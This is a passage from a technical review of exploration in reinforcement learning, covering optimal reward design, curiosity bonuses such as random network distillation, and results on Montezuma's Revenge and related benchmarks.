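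Their alternative, Mentee, leaves exploration to a trusted mentor. It is more likely to let the mentor choose an action when it expects to learn more from the result, and the probability of deferring falls to zero over time. With a bounded horizon, Mentee's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. This guarantee is weaker than optimality, and Mentee is only as safe as its mentor.

### The π-guessing game

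In the examples so far, agents explore forever to guarantee good results in every possible environment. *Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) describes an environment where the expected reward gives an agent a reason to keep exploring. A student tries to learn the digits of π from a teacher. Each day, the student submits a sequence of any length. The teacher pays the student if every digit is correct and charges a fee if any digit is wrong. Both the payment and the fee increase with the length of the sequence.

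If payments have an upper limit and the student discounts future rewards, there is an optimal policy that eventually stops exploring. The student learns nothing from repeating a correct sequence, so once repeating it is the best choice, it stays the best choice. The same is true for the gambler who goes back to the known machine.

In the version that Arumugam and colleagues analyze, payments have no limit, and random positive whole numbers with an average of τ replace the digits. A correct sequence of *k* numbers pays αᵏ, and a wrong one of the same length costs αᵏ⁻¹(α + 1)/(τ − 1). With α = 2 and τ = 4, a player who knows *k* numbers has these options:

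- Repeating the known sequence earns 2ᵏ.
- Guessing the next number has a ¼ chance of success. It earns 2ᵏ⁺¹ if it succeeds and loses 2ᵏ if it fails.

The chance stays at ¼ after each failure if the player guesses 1, 2, 3 and so on, because the numbers follow a geometric distribution. A guess loses a quarter of 2ᵏ on average, so it gives up 1.25 × 2ᵏ compared with repeating. If it succeeds, every later play earns 2ᵏ more. By the rough rule for the value of a test, guessing is worthwhile if

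1.25 × 2ᵏ < *N* × ¼ × 2ᵏ,

which means *N* > 5. The factor 2ᵏ cancels, so the hundredth number is as worthwhile to find as the first. A player who stops at any point could do better by finding one more number and stopping then.

Always guessing is no better. Finding each new number takes four guesses on average, and the player loses more on the three failures than the success earns. The average loss is 1 while finding the first number and doubles with each number after that, so the average total after ten numbers is −1,023. A player who stopped guessing after finding the first number would earn 2 on every later play.

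With discounting, *N* becomes γ/(1 − γ), so finding another number is worthwhile if γ is above 5/6, or about 0.833. Arumugam and colleagues give a range of γ ≥ 0.85 for this example, which doesn't fit their own general condition, τ < γ(α − 1)/(2(1 − γ)). With α = 2 and τ = 4, that condition holds only if γ is above 8/9, or about 0.889. But the condition is stricter than necessary for the argument against stopping, which still holds at 0.85.

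### Whether the player should mix at random

Arumugam and colleagues conclude that the player should choose at random between guessing and repeating. They conjecture that, as the game gets longer, the best probability of exploiting approaches (α + 1)/(α + τ), which is ½ in this example. This figure comes from a cycle of six plays for each number: three wrong guesses, one right guess and two repeats. The right guess is counted as exploitation along with the two repeats, but by the paper's own definition only the repeats are exploitation, so the share would be ⅓.

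Backward induction gives a different answer when the player knows how many plays remain. Let *v* be the expected total from the plays after this one, divided by 2ᵏ. In the same units, repeating is worth 1 + *v* and guessing 1.25*v* − 0.25, so guessing is better when *v* is above 5. The best policy is therefore to guess until six plays remain, then repeat the longest known sequence until the end. Over 20 plays, this policy earns about 115 on average, while a player who guesses or repeats with equal probability earns about 29. The paper's proof doesn't cover this policy because it is limited to players who make the same number of repeats after every discovery.

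If the game never ends, the player has no last six plays to save the repeats for. Replacing any repeat with another guess increases the long-run total, but a player who never repeats only loses money. So no policy is best, and Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen. Their theorems against always exploring and against ever stopping exploration still hold, but neither implies that an even mixture of guessing and repeating is optimal.

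Unlimited rewards alone don't keep exploration worthwhile either. Suppose a correct sequence of *k* numbers earns *k* instead of 2ᵏ, and a wrong guess earns 0. A guess gives up an average of *k* − (*k* + 1)/4 in immediate reward and has a ¼ chance of adding 1 to every later play. At γ = 0.99, the later plays have a total weight of 99, so the player should stop after finding 34 numbers. Under a fixed discount factor, exploration remains worthwhile only if the gains keep up with the reward given up. Arumugam and colleagues suggest that answers from language models might be similar, since there may be no upper limit on how satisfied users can be. Their argument would also require further improvements to stay large enough to justify trying worse answers.

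### When old information expires

In a changing environment, exploration can remain worthwhile even if rewards are bounded and the agent already knows the rules. Suppose one machine gives a reward of 0.6 on every play. A second machine gives 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, and at each step it has a 1% chance of switching states. The agent knows all this but can see the second machine's state only by playing it.

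An agent that finds the second machine off should switch to the known one and check again later. Right after a failure, the second machine is almost certainly still off, but the probability that it is on rises toward ½ over time. The agent earns the highest long-run average, about 0.765 per step, if it plays the known machine 17 times before each check and stays with the second machine whenever it is on. An agent that never checks again earns 0.6, and one that could always see the second machine's state would earn 0.8.

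If the second machine switches ten times less often, the best interval between checks rises from 17 plays to 54. The result of each check stays accurate for longer, so the agent can check less often and, when it finds the machine on, keep playing it for longer. Lowering the exploration rate toward zero, as many algorithms do, would be a mistake in either case, because the intervals between checks would eventually become far too long.

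Inq's information gain is the expected change in the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in, including the rules by which that environment changes. An agent that already knows the switching probability has no more of this information to gain, but it still benefits from checking whether the machine is on. These checks are part of ordinary reward maximization, and a Bayes-optimal agent would keep making them as long as they were worthwhile.

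Research on continual learning, in which an agent never finishes learning, often starts from the "big world hypothesis" that the world is much larger than the agent, so the agent can't learn or store everything that matters. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) proposes "interactivity" as a goal for such agents. Unlike curiosity based on information gain, this goal doesn't require an accurate model of the world. A limited agent may have to discard what it learned, and would then need to explore again even if the world hadn't changed. Arumugam and colleagues expect continual learning to require lasting exploration, but their theorems cover only unchanging environments.

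The number of remaining rewards still matters in a changing environment. After 17 plays of the known machine, the second machine has a 15% chance of being on. Checking it at that point gives up about 0.45 in expected reward, and each later play can recover only about 0.06, so if fewer than eight plays will follow the check, the agent should stay with the known machine until the end.

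## Reward functions chosen for success over a whole lifetime

A Bayes-optimal agent explores when it calculates that the information will be worth the reward it gives up. Few real learners can do this calculation, yet many explore anyway. Rats will cross an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar space, and children start exploring soon after birth, before they could have learned that it's useful. Evolution seems to have made exploring rewarding in itself, so individuals don't have to calculate its value.

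Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed this idea into the optimal reward framework. It separates two roles that one reward function usually fills. Fitness measures how well a whole lifetime went, by the standards of evolution or of a designer. Reward is the signal from which the learner learns at each step. The optimal reward function is the one whose learner achieves the most fitness on average:

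*r*ₒₚₜ = the *r* in *R* that maximizes E[*F*(*h*)], with *h* ~ ⟨*A*(*r*), *M*⟩ and *M* ~ *P*.

*R* is the set of candidate reward functions, and *M* is an environment drawn from a distribution *P*. The history *h* is everything that happens when the learner *A* runs in *M* with reward function *r*, and *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that history. A lifetime is the learner's entire run, however many episodes it contains.

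For example, suppose the gambler in the two-machine problem can't do backward induction and always plays the machine with the higher estimated payout. This gambler never tries the untested machine, whose estimate starts 0.1 lower, unless a designer adds a bonus of more than 0.1 for the first play of an untested machine. After that first play, the gambler's simple rule matches the optimal one in games of up to four plays, so the bonus slightly lowers the average total in a three-play game and raises it in a four-play game. A designer would therefore include the bonus for lifetimes of four plays but not three, and the gambler wouldn't need to know the length of the game.

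If the candidate reward functions include fitness itself, the best of them can't do worse than fitness, so it isn't surprising when a search finds a better one. The experiments are interesting because they show how much better the winning reward function does and what it looks like.

### The boxes experiment

In the main experiment, an agent moves around a 6 × 6 grid divided by walls into four rooms. Two of the four corners hold boxes, so there are six possible layouts, and the boxes stay in the same corners for the agent's whole life. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one step, and the agent can eat during that step before the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 at each step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness and leaves the agent satiated for one step. The agent is hungry the rest of the time.

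The agent uses Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration and γ = 0.99. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions, each of which gave a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and box status. None of them could refer to the agent's location. In one condition, lifetimes lasted 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the other, they lasted 20,000 steps, but the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. These reward functions won:

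| State of the agent and boxes | Food throughout | Food in second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open and one closed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

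Opening a box does not by itself feed the agent, but in both conditions a hungry agent gets more reward when it opens a box than at any other time. The rewards for being hungry are negative in the second condition, but only the differences between rewards affect the agent's choices, and opening a box earns 0.04 more than any other hungry state.

The second condition shows most clearly why this helps. The best reward function based on fitness alone gave 0.5 for eating and −0.01 for everything else. There is no food in the first half of life, so every step brings −0.01 and the agent has no reason to prefer the boxes to any other part of the grid. When the food arrives, it still has to learn that opening the boxes leads to a meal. An agent with the winning reward function spends the first half opening boxes, so it already knows how to open them when the food appears. From step 10,000 on, it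 ate at a nearly constant rate, while the other agent's rate started lower and climbed.

Even an agent that knew about the food in advance would have had no reason to practice, because at γ = 0.99 a meal 10,000 steps away has a weight of about 10⁻⁴⁴. The same meal has full weight in the fitness measure. The reward for opening boxes gives a shortsighted learner an immediate reason to prepare for later meals. This works because food comes from boxes in every layout. Each agent still has to learn where the boxes are, since their locations differ from one lifetime to the next.

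A drive can be too strong. Under some of the losing reward functions, agents kept both boxes open more often than under the winning one, but they didn't take the time to eat. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) found a similar balance in a grid with food and water, where only food counted toward fitness but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and a much larger penalty kept the agent drinking when it should have been eating.

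### How the best reward changes with lifetime

The boxes experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a longer lifetime, because its longer condition also delays the food. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, varied only the lifetime. The agent moves around a grid with an endless supply of worms in one corner and of fish in another. The designer values eating a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1, but the agent can eat a fish only if it has carried a worm to the fish without eating it. For each lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, in intervals of 1,000, Sorg searched for the best rewards for eating a worm, eating a fish and eating nothing.

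| Lifetime in steps | Best reward for a worm | Best reward for a fish | Main food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | Slightly positive | None | Worms |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive | Strongly negative | Worms |
| 26,000 or more | Strongly negative | Strongly positive | Fish |

The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. If it lived somewhat longer than that, it could learn but wouldn't have enough time left to benefit from the skill. The best reward function for these lifetimes therefore penalizes fish, even though the designer values one fish as much as 25 worms.

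The switch at 26,000 steps fits the rough rule for the value of a test. An agent that eats worms collects about 0.04 per step, so it gives up about 480 if it spends 12,000 steps learning to fish. To recover this in the remaining 14,000 steps, it has to collect about 0.034 more per step from fishing than it would from worms. Agents that received the designer's own values, shifted by the best constant, needed lifetimes of about 40,000 steps before they gained from fishing.

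Sorg kept the learner's γ at 0.99 in all these runs, and the learner had no information about how long it would live. Its lifespan affected it only through the reward function the search selected. None of the candidate reward functions could reward novelty, so the experiment is about investing in a difficult skill rather than about curiosity, but the trade-off is the same.

### Learning the reward function by gradient

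Trying every candidate works for a handful of numbers but not for a neural network with thousands of parameters. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, replaced the exhaustive search with small adjustments to the reward function during the agent's lifetime. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, trained a neural network as the reward function across many lifetimes, using two nested loops:

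- **Inner loop.** An agent with a random policy starts a new task. Every few steps, the algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of the learned reward within the current episode.
- **Outer loop.** After five of these adjustments, the algorithm calculates how a small change in the reward function would have altered the policy and, through it, the extrinsic reward. It then changes the reward function in the direction that increases the extrinsic reward.

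At the end of each lifetime, the algorithm discards the policy and keeps the reward function. The outer loop made 200,000 updates to the reward function, each averaged over 64 lifetimes. Tracing the effects of a change in the reward function through thousands of policy updates is impractical, so another network estimates the lifetime's remaining extrinsic reward.

The reward network receives the history of the agent's whole lifetime, while the policy receives only the current observation. The reward can therefore carry information from one episode to the next. A reward network that received only the current step did much worse.

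In the Empty Rooms task, the agent starts every episode in the same place and has to find an invisible goal in one of four rooms. The goal stays in one place for a lifetime of 200 episodes and moves for the next lifetime. An episode ends at the goal or after 100 steps. The learned reward function drew agents to unvisited places until they found the goal, then sent them straight back to it in every later episode. New agents learned faster with it than with the extrinsic reward alone or a hand-made bonus for rarely visited states. That bonus and a hand-made curiosity reward also made agents search, but kept drawing them away from the goal after they had found it.

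This comparison favors the learned reward because it was trained over many earlier lifetimes, each with exactly one goal. The hand-made bonuses used no information from them.

### Training for a lifetime or for an episode

Another of Zheng and colleagues' tasks shows a limitation of training a reward function for single episodes. A room contains three objects, and an episode ends when the agent reaches one. For each lifetime of 50 episodes, the computer draws object A's reward uniformly from −1 to 1, B's from −0.5 to 0 and C's from 0 to 0.5. C's average reward is 0.25 and A's is 0, so C is the better choice for any single episode. Choosing C every time earns an average of 12.5 over the lifetime, without discounting.

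Trying A and C once each and then returning to the better one earns 0.25 over the first two episodes and an average of 0.396 in each of the other 48, for a total of 19.25. Agents with a reward function trained for lifetime return came close to this strategy. The reward function steered them to A and C in the first episodes and, once they had tried both, to the better one. It discouraged them from visiting B throughout.

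Training the reward function for episodic return gave worse results in this task and in two variants, one where the agent must first pick up a key and one where A and C swap rewards every 250 episodes. When A turns out badly, the episodic objective penalizes the reward function for sending the agent there but doesn't count what the discovery adds to later episodes. The paper reports these comparisons only as learning curves.

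Zheng and colleagues don't list Empty Rooms among the tasks where the lifetime objective helped. A likely reason is that the agent doesn't give up any reward by searching there. It earns nothing until it finds the goal, and it receives the reward for finding it in the same episode, so even an objective that covers one episode encourages the search.

The lifetime return in these experiments also depends mostly on near-term rewards, because its discount factor of 0.99 per step puts 95% of the weight on the next 299 steps. That covers about 30 episodes in the three-object task, where an episode lasts at most 10 steps, but only about three full-length episodes in Empty Rooms. The results therefore show the benefit of counting rewards beyond the current episode more than the benefit of counting them over a whole lifetime.

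In the task where A and C swap rewards, the learned reward function began penalizing the agent's current favorite a few episodes before each swap, so the agent was less committed to it when the swap came. A reward function with access to the lifetime's history can therefore respond to timing. In principle, it could also stop rewarding exploration near the end of the lifetime, which the gambler's fixed bonus cannot do.

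RL², which carries a trained policy into each new task instead of a reward function, learned faster than agents with the learned reward because its policy could already navigate the grid. But when Zheng and colleagues reversed the meaning of the movement actions, RL² did poorly, while the learned reward still worked. The learned reward also helped agents that used a different learning algorithm.

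Later methods remove some technical restrictions. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024) learns reward functions for lifetime return without calculating gradients through the agent's learning. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) derives an update that works for any reinforcement learning agent, not just the family of algorithms that the earlier gradient calculation required.

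### A substitute for calculating the value of information

These results support the view that drives such as curiosity, which reward exploration, can increase fitness because the learner can't calculate for itself what the information is worth. If it could, fitness would be the only reward it needed. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who similarly argued that a person who fully understood the world would do best by caring only about the number of their descendants, but that everyone else benefits from valuing intermediate steps such as eating.

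Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this by varying a limit on the agent. Their agent looked for worms at the ends of three short corridors and could plan between 0 and 9 steps ahead. The designer could add a reward for actions that the agent hadn't taken recently. This extra reward made no difference at depth 0, because the agent didn't plan at all, or at depth 8 or more, because it could plan a route to the worm from anywhere. It helped at the depths in between, in some cases by at least as much as planning two steps further.

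The agent could see the worm in this experiment, so the extra reward made up for the agent's short-sightedness rather than for missing information. A second version hid the worm unless the agent was standing on it. Whenever the agent ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other corridors, so the agent had to keep searching throughout its life.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
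|---|---|
| Reward for eating only | 0.009 |
| Random actions | 6.0 |
| Reward for eating and for actions not taken recently | 74.5 |
| Planner that tracks where the worm could be | 115.3 |

When rewarded only for eating, the agent kept returning to a place where it had once found food, because its model of the environment couldn't represent that it had just checked there. The reward for neglected actions got it to search all the corridors in turn, and it ate about two-thirds as much as the planner. The planner searched without this reward because its calculations included what it didn't yet know.

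The claim that an unlimited agent gains nothing from an extra drive is partly true by definition, since Sorg and colleagues define that agent as the best possible one. The experiments support the less obvious claim that which drive is useful depends on the agent's limitation. In another grid, the agent's sensors couldn't distinguish two positions in a dark room, so it kept entering the room but failing to cross it. The best reward function strongly penalized places where the agent's predictions were poor and gave a small bonus for untried actions. With it, the agent took the longer way around and ate 90 worms per 1,000 steps instead of 14. A curiosity bonus for prediction errors would have drawn the agent into the room.

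Sorg's thesis comes closest to replacing the value of information itself. Sorg's agent plans as if the average of all the environments it considers possible were the true one, instead of planning Bayes-optimally. With this planning alone, it would never try the untested machine in the two-machine problem, just like the gambler without a bonus. Sorg adds a reward based on the variance of the agent's beliefs, which for the untested machine is 1/12 at first and 1/18 after one play. If this reward is scaled correctly, the agent provably explores efficiently. Someone still has to choose the scale, and the best choice depends on how many plays the agent will have, as with the gambler's bonus.

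### Whether the search builds in the answer

One objection is that these searches found useful drives because the researchers had put them among the candidates. In the boxes experiment, reward functions could depend only on hunger and the boxes, and Singh and colleagues chose the values to test after some experience with the same environments. They also set the rate at which boxes close so that running between the two would work better than waiting at one. In the experiment with hidden worms, the candidates combined just two features, eating and how recently the agent had taken an action, and the researchers chose the second because they expected it to produce systematic exploration.

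Because of this objection, the experiments are weak evidence that selection would produce a given drive from scratch, but they are still good evidence about when that drive is useful. A search could have given any feature a zero or negative weight, as it did for poorly predicted places in the dark room. The researchers' choice of features also didn't determine that the best reward for fish would change sign at 26,000 steps.

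*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) reviews several kinds of intrinsic reward that people designed by intuition and describes how each can fail. For example, rewarding an agent for influence over what happens next can keep it in a small area where it can easily switch among many states.

Zheng and colleagues' network works from the agent's raw history, so it does not need hand-picked features. But the researchers chose the tasks, and the network learned the regularities of those tasks. In Empty Rooms, it stopped rewarding exploration as soon as the agent found a goal, because no training lifetime had contained a second goal. In a building with a richer goal two rooms away, the same reward function would probably keep the agent at the first goal it found.

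## Curiosity that continues past game over in Montezuma's Revenge

Learning a reward function takes many training lifetimes, so designers more often write a curiosity bonus by hand. They then have to decide how far ahead the agent should count future bonuses, which need not be as far as for the task's rewards. The best-known test of this choice uses Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure in an underground pyramid. The first level has 24 rooms, with locked doors, moving skulls, laser gates and disappearing bridges.

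### Why the game defeated earlier agents

Carlson (2026) recounts in *TopoExplore* that DQN, the first algorithm to reach human level on many Atari games, scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. Even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) report in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that an agent acting at random picks up the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million.

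Random play does eventually find the first reward, so poor exploration may not be the only reason early agents failed. Later agents reliably scored about 2,500 points without any special exploration method, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. A higher discount factor (γ) also helps because it gives distant rewards more weight, with a reward 300 steps away weighted at 5% when γ = 0.99 and 74% when γ = 0.999. By 2016, an agent given a bonus based on approximate visit counts had reached 15 rooms. Over the next two years, the only methods that did better used human demonstrations or the game's internal memory.

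### Turning prediction error into a novelty bonus

Random network distillation (RND) estimates how familiar a screen is without counting visits, so it still works when the same screen almost never reappears. It uses two neural networks, each of which turns a screen into a list of numbers. The target network has random weights that never change, so its output is arbitrary but always the same for the same screen. The predictor network learns to reproduce that output on the screens the agent sees. The bonus for a screen *s* is the squared difference between the two:

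*i*(*s*) = ‖predictor(*s*) − target(*s*)‖².

Neural networks usually predict better on inputs that resemble their training data, so the bonus is small for familiar screens and large for new ones. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The more examples of the other digit the training set contained, the smaller the predictor's error on new images of that digit. A predictor could in principle learn to copy the target on every possible input, which would remove the bonus everywhere, but this didn't happen with ordinary training.

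Many earlier curiosity bonuses rewarded errors in predicting the next screen. An agent with such a bonus may stop in front of a television showing static, because it can never learn to predict the picture. In the researchers' Montezuma's Revenge setup, the game randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of taking the one it had just chosen. An agent with this kind of bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because it couldn't predict whether one more step would take it across the boundary. It averaged 400 points, against 8,152 for RND.

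RND avoids this trap because its predictor works from the screen the agent has already reached. But static also produces screens that the agent has never seen, so RND is not immune to noise. In *Never Give Up*, Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) built a maze whose walls changed color at every step and ended the episode if the agent touched them. An agent with an RND bonus learned to avoid the walls but didn't explore, because it could see new color patterns by stepping back and forth. Their own agent compared only features that help identify the action it had just taken. These features leave out the wall colors, and the agent searched the maze branch by branch. Other methods, including those in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) and *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), reward improvement in prediction instead of prediction error, so static stops producing a reward once the agent can't get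 better at predicting it.

### Two returns that end at different points

In the RND agent, the extrinsic return stops at "game over", but the intrinsic return continues into the next game. Burda and colleagues illustrate the reason with a player, Alice, who attempts a difficult maneuver to reach what may be a secret room. If she fails, she loses only the time it takes to replay the familiar beginning. An agent whose intrinsic return stopped at game over would treat the failure as the loss of everything new it could still see.

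Suppose an agent can stay where it is and collect bonuses worth 3 in total, or attempt a jump. With probability 0.2, the jump leads to unexplored rooms worth 10, and otherwise it ends the game. If the intrinsic return stops at game over, the jump is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the agent stays. If the return continues into a new game with bonuses worth 2.5, the jump is worth 2 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 4, so the agent jumps.

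Applying the same rule to game points would be a mistake, because an agent could pick up a reward near the start, deliberately die, restart and repeat this forever. This works much less well for curiosity, because the bonus shrinks each time the agent sees the same screens.

The two returns can have different rules because the total return is simply their sum. The agent's network has two outputs, one for the expected game reward still to come and one for the expected bonuses, and the value of a state is

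*V*(*s*) = *V*ᴱ(*s*) + *V*ᴵ(*s*).

The returns from game reward and from bonuses can have separate discount factors, γᴱ and γᴵ. If the last step of a game brings a game reward *e* and a bonus *i*, training moves the estimate of the game-reward return toward *e* and the estimate of the bonus return toward *i* + γᴵ*V*ᴵ(first screen of the next game). Pardo and colleagues' grid agent handled its time limit in a similar way. A single policy learns from a weighted sum of the two returns.

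Even when curiosity continues past game over, the discount factor γᴵ limits how far ahead the agent looks. At γᴵ = 0.99, 95% of the weight on future intrinsic rewards falls within about 20 seconds of play, so the next game matters only when the agent may soon die. At γᴵ = 0.999, the same share falls within about 200 seconds.

### What the experiments found

Burda and colleagues first trained agents on the bonus alone, with no reward for scoring points. Most of their experiments ran 128 copies of the game in parallel for nearly two billion frames in total. Agents whose curiosity continued past game over found more rooms and scored more points than those whose curiosity stopped there. With continuing curiosity, γᴵ = 0.999 led to more rooms than 0.99, and one of the five runs reached 21 rooms. Four of the five had a best score of 6,700. Their scores didn't stay that high, because picking up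 the same objects soon stopped being new.

With game reward added and both discount factors at 0.99, agents whose curiosity continued past game over still found more rooms than agents whose curiosity stopped there, but the margin was smaller and the mean scores were about the same. Burda and colleagues suggest that game reward preserves useful behavior that a purely curious agent would drop. When both returns stopped at game over, a single value estimate did slightly better than two, so two are useful because they allow the returns to have different horizons.

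Raising γᴱ to 0.999 while γᴵ stayed at 0.99 greatly improved the score. Raising γᴵ to 0.999 as well made it worse.

### How much of this is due to the horizon

The results without game reward fit the general pattern that agents explore more when more future rewards count. But the mechanism differs from the gambler's, because the RND agent doesn't calculate what a discovery will be worth later. The agent loses less by dying when its curiosity continues past game over, so the experiment shows that a longer horizon makes a curious agent take more risks, not that it makes the agent value information more.

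Another cause, according to the companion paper *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), is that the end-of-episode signal gives away information about the task. In Breakout, an agent that receives 1 point for every step it stays alive achieves a high score, because long games are usually good ones. A bonus that is never negative creates a similar incentive to survive if the return stops at death. This incentive can help in Breakout, but it can discourage exploration in Montezuma's Revenge, where the unexplored rooms lie beyond deadly obstacles. Without the signal, the paper's agents still tended to avoid dying, because death sent them back to a part of the game they could already predict.

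A higher γᴵ hurt performance, which shows that a longer horizon isn't always better for curiosity. A likely reason is that bonuses shrink as the agent learns, so an estimate that looks 3,000 steps ahead includes bonuses that will have faded before the agent can collect them. The evidence for this effect is weak, however, because rerunning the best setting with ten new random seeds gave results very different from the original average over five. The researchers think that a few early choices, such as whether to leave the first room by the left or the right, strongly affect how a run turns out.

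Curiosity also failed at the hardest part of the level, which is reaching the last room behind two locked doors. The level has six doors but only four single-use keys, so the agent has to save two keys and give up the immediate reward for opening two easier doors. The bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for that lost reward, and agents saved them only rarely, by accident. Letting curiosity continue past game over doesn't help, because the agent loses its keys when the game restarts. One run with longer training did visit all 24 rooms and finish the level once, scoring 17,500.

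### Novelty within an episode and over all training

A bonus can also be episodic in a different sense, where the agent's record of what it has seen is emptied at the start of each episode. Such a bonus rewards the agent for anything it hasn't yet seen in the current episode, even if it saw it many times in earlier episodes. RND's predictor never resets, so RND measures lifelong novelty instead.

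*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) gives a small example where the episodic bonus fails. Several corridors lead away from the start, only one has a reward at its end, and an episode is just long enough to walk down one of them. If each corridor has ten cells and the agent earns a bonus of 1 for each cell that is new in that episode, every corridor gives a total of 10 in every episode, so the agent has no reason to try a different one. With a lifelong bonus of 1/√*n* for the *n*th visit to a cell, a corridor gives only 5 on the fourth walk, while an untried one still gives 10.

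The lifelong bonus fails when the map changes between episodes. After 100 visits to the top left corner of earlier maps, the agent gets a bonus of only about 0.1 for going there, even if the goal of the new map is in that corner. Henaff and colleagues tested both bonuses and their product in small games where the best possible reward is about 1.

| Task | What the bonus tracks | Lifelong | Episodic | Product |
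|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same corridors every episode | Position | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| New rooms every episode | Position | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| New rooms every episode | On-screen messages | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

The last row shows that a changing map isn't a problem for the lifelong bonus if the bonus tracks something that means the same thing on every map. For example, a message that a door has opened indicates progress on any map. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the rooms are the same in every game, RND did well and an episodic bonus did poorly.

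The *Never Give Up* agent also multiplies the two kinds of novelty:

bonus = episodic novelty × min(max(α, 1), 5),

where α is 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which the RND error exceeds its average. A screen two standard deviations above average earns three times the episodic bonus. A very familiar one still earns the full episodic bonus, because the multiplier never falls below 1. The agent therefore keeps a reason to pass through familiar rooms on the way to new ones. In Montezuma's Revenge, a version with a single policy averaged 8,700 points with the RND multiplier and 3,000 without it. In another Atari game, Pitfall!, where many rooms look alike, the multiplier lowered the average from 15,200 to 9,400.

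Because this bonus never fades, the full agent learns 32 policies that give curiosity different weights, down to zero. The most curious policy uses γ = 0.99, and the one that ignores curiosity uses γ = 0.997. The researchers explain that a short horizon is enough for the bonuses, which arrive at almost every step, while game rewards may be far away.

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes its successor, which learns which horizon to use. At the start of each episode, the agent uses a bandit algorithm to pick one of 32 combinations of curiosity and discount factor based on recent game scores. In several games, it began with curious, short-sighted policies and later moved to less curious ones that looked further ahead. It was the first agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a common Atari test set.

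Agent57 also learns separate value estimates for game reward and curiosity. One test of this design used an empty room with a coin that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The policy with the most weight on curiosity learned to avoid the coin, because taking it would end the curiosity bonuses. If each new cell gives a bonus of 0.1, visiting 100 of them adds up to 10 before discounting, compared with 1 for the coin. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues note that the conflict would disappear if the episode continued after the coin. When the curiosity return stops with the episode, an agent can therefore learn to avoid rewarding goals as well as danger.

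### Exploring without the memory to use it

None of these bonuses helps an agent that can't remember what it finds. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, August 2026) tested two episodic bonuses on five kinds of network with memory and one without. In one task, the agent has to find an invisible path across a grid. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so the agent can learn from each mistake it remembers.

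| Network | Success without a bonus | Success with a bonus (E3B) |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6% | 0% |
| LSTM | 14% | 17% |
| GRU | 14% | 18% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 34% |
| RetNet | 16% | 56% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 63% |

The bonus helped most where the network could remember a long path. In a second task, the agent only had to look for one object and remember which of two it was. The bonus raised the LSTM, GRU and RetNet from chance to above 90% on this task, because even a simple memory can hold one fact. In a third task, the agent's actions had no effect on the sequence it was shown, and the bonuses made almost no difference.

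When Malegaonkar and colleagues added a small penalty for each wrong step on the invisible path, the success rate of every network without a bonus fell to zero. The agents stayed on cells they knew to be safe, even though the penalty didn't change the best policy. Either bonus made them leave those cells again, including one that was only 0.3 times the penalty per step. The tests cover only small grid tasks and one learning algorithm, and don't include a purely lifelong bonus such as RND.

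### How the game stands now

The highest scores now come from methods that don't train a policy to pursue curiosity. An agent with a lifelong bonus can use up the novelty near a promising area, wander off, and have no bonus to lead it back. Go-Explore, introduced in 2019, avoids this by keeping an archive of the places it has reached, returning directly to one of them, and exploring from there. Carlson added a bonus for returning to places that border an unvisited room the agent has walked all the way around. This usually got the agent into such rooms sooner, but they are rare in Montezuma's Revenge, and the score didn't change.

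*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) runs many copies of the game with mostly random actions. When a copy loses a life, it restarts from the position of the surviving copy with the most points. RND error breaks ties, which are common because points are rare. Exploration failed without this use of RND. A second phase trains a policy on the best routes, starting near the end of each and working backward.

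| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| RND | 8,152 |
| MEME, a successor to Agent57 | 9,429 |
| Go-Explore without game-specific knowledge | 43,791 |
| Mhammedi and Cohan | 196,312 |

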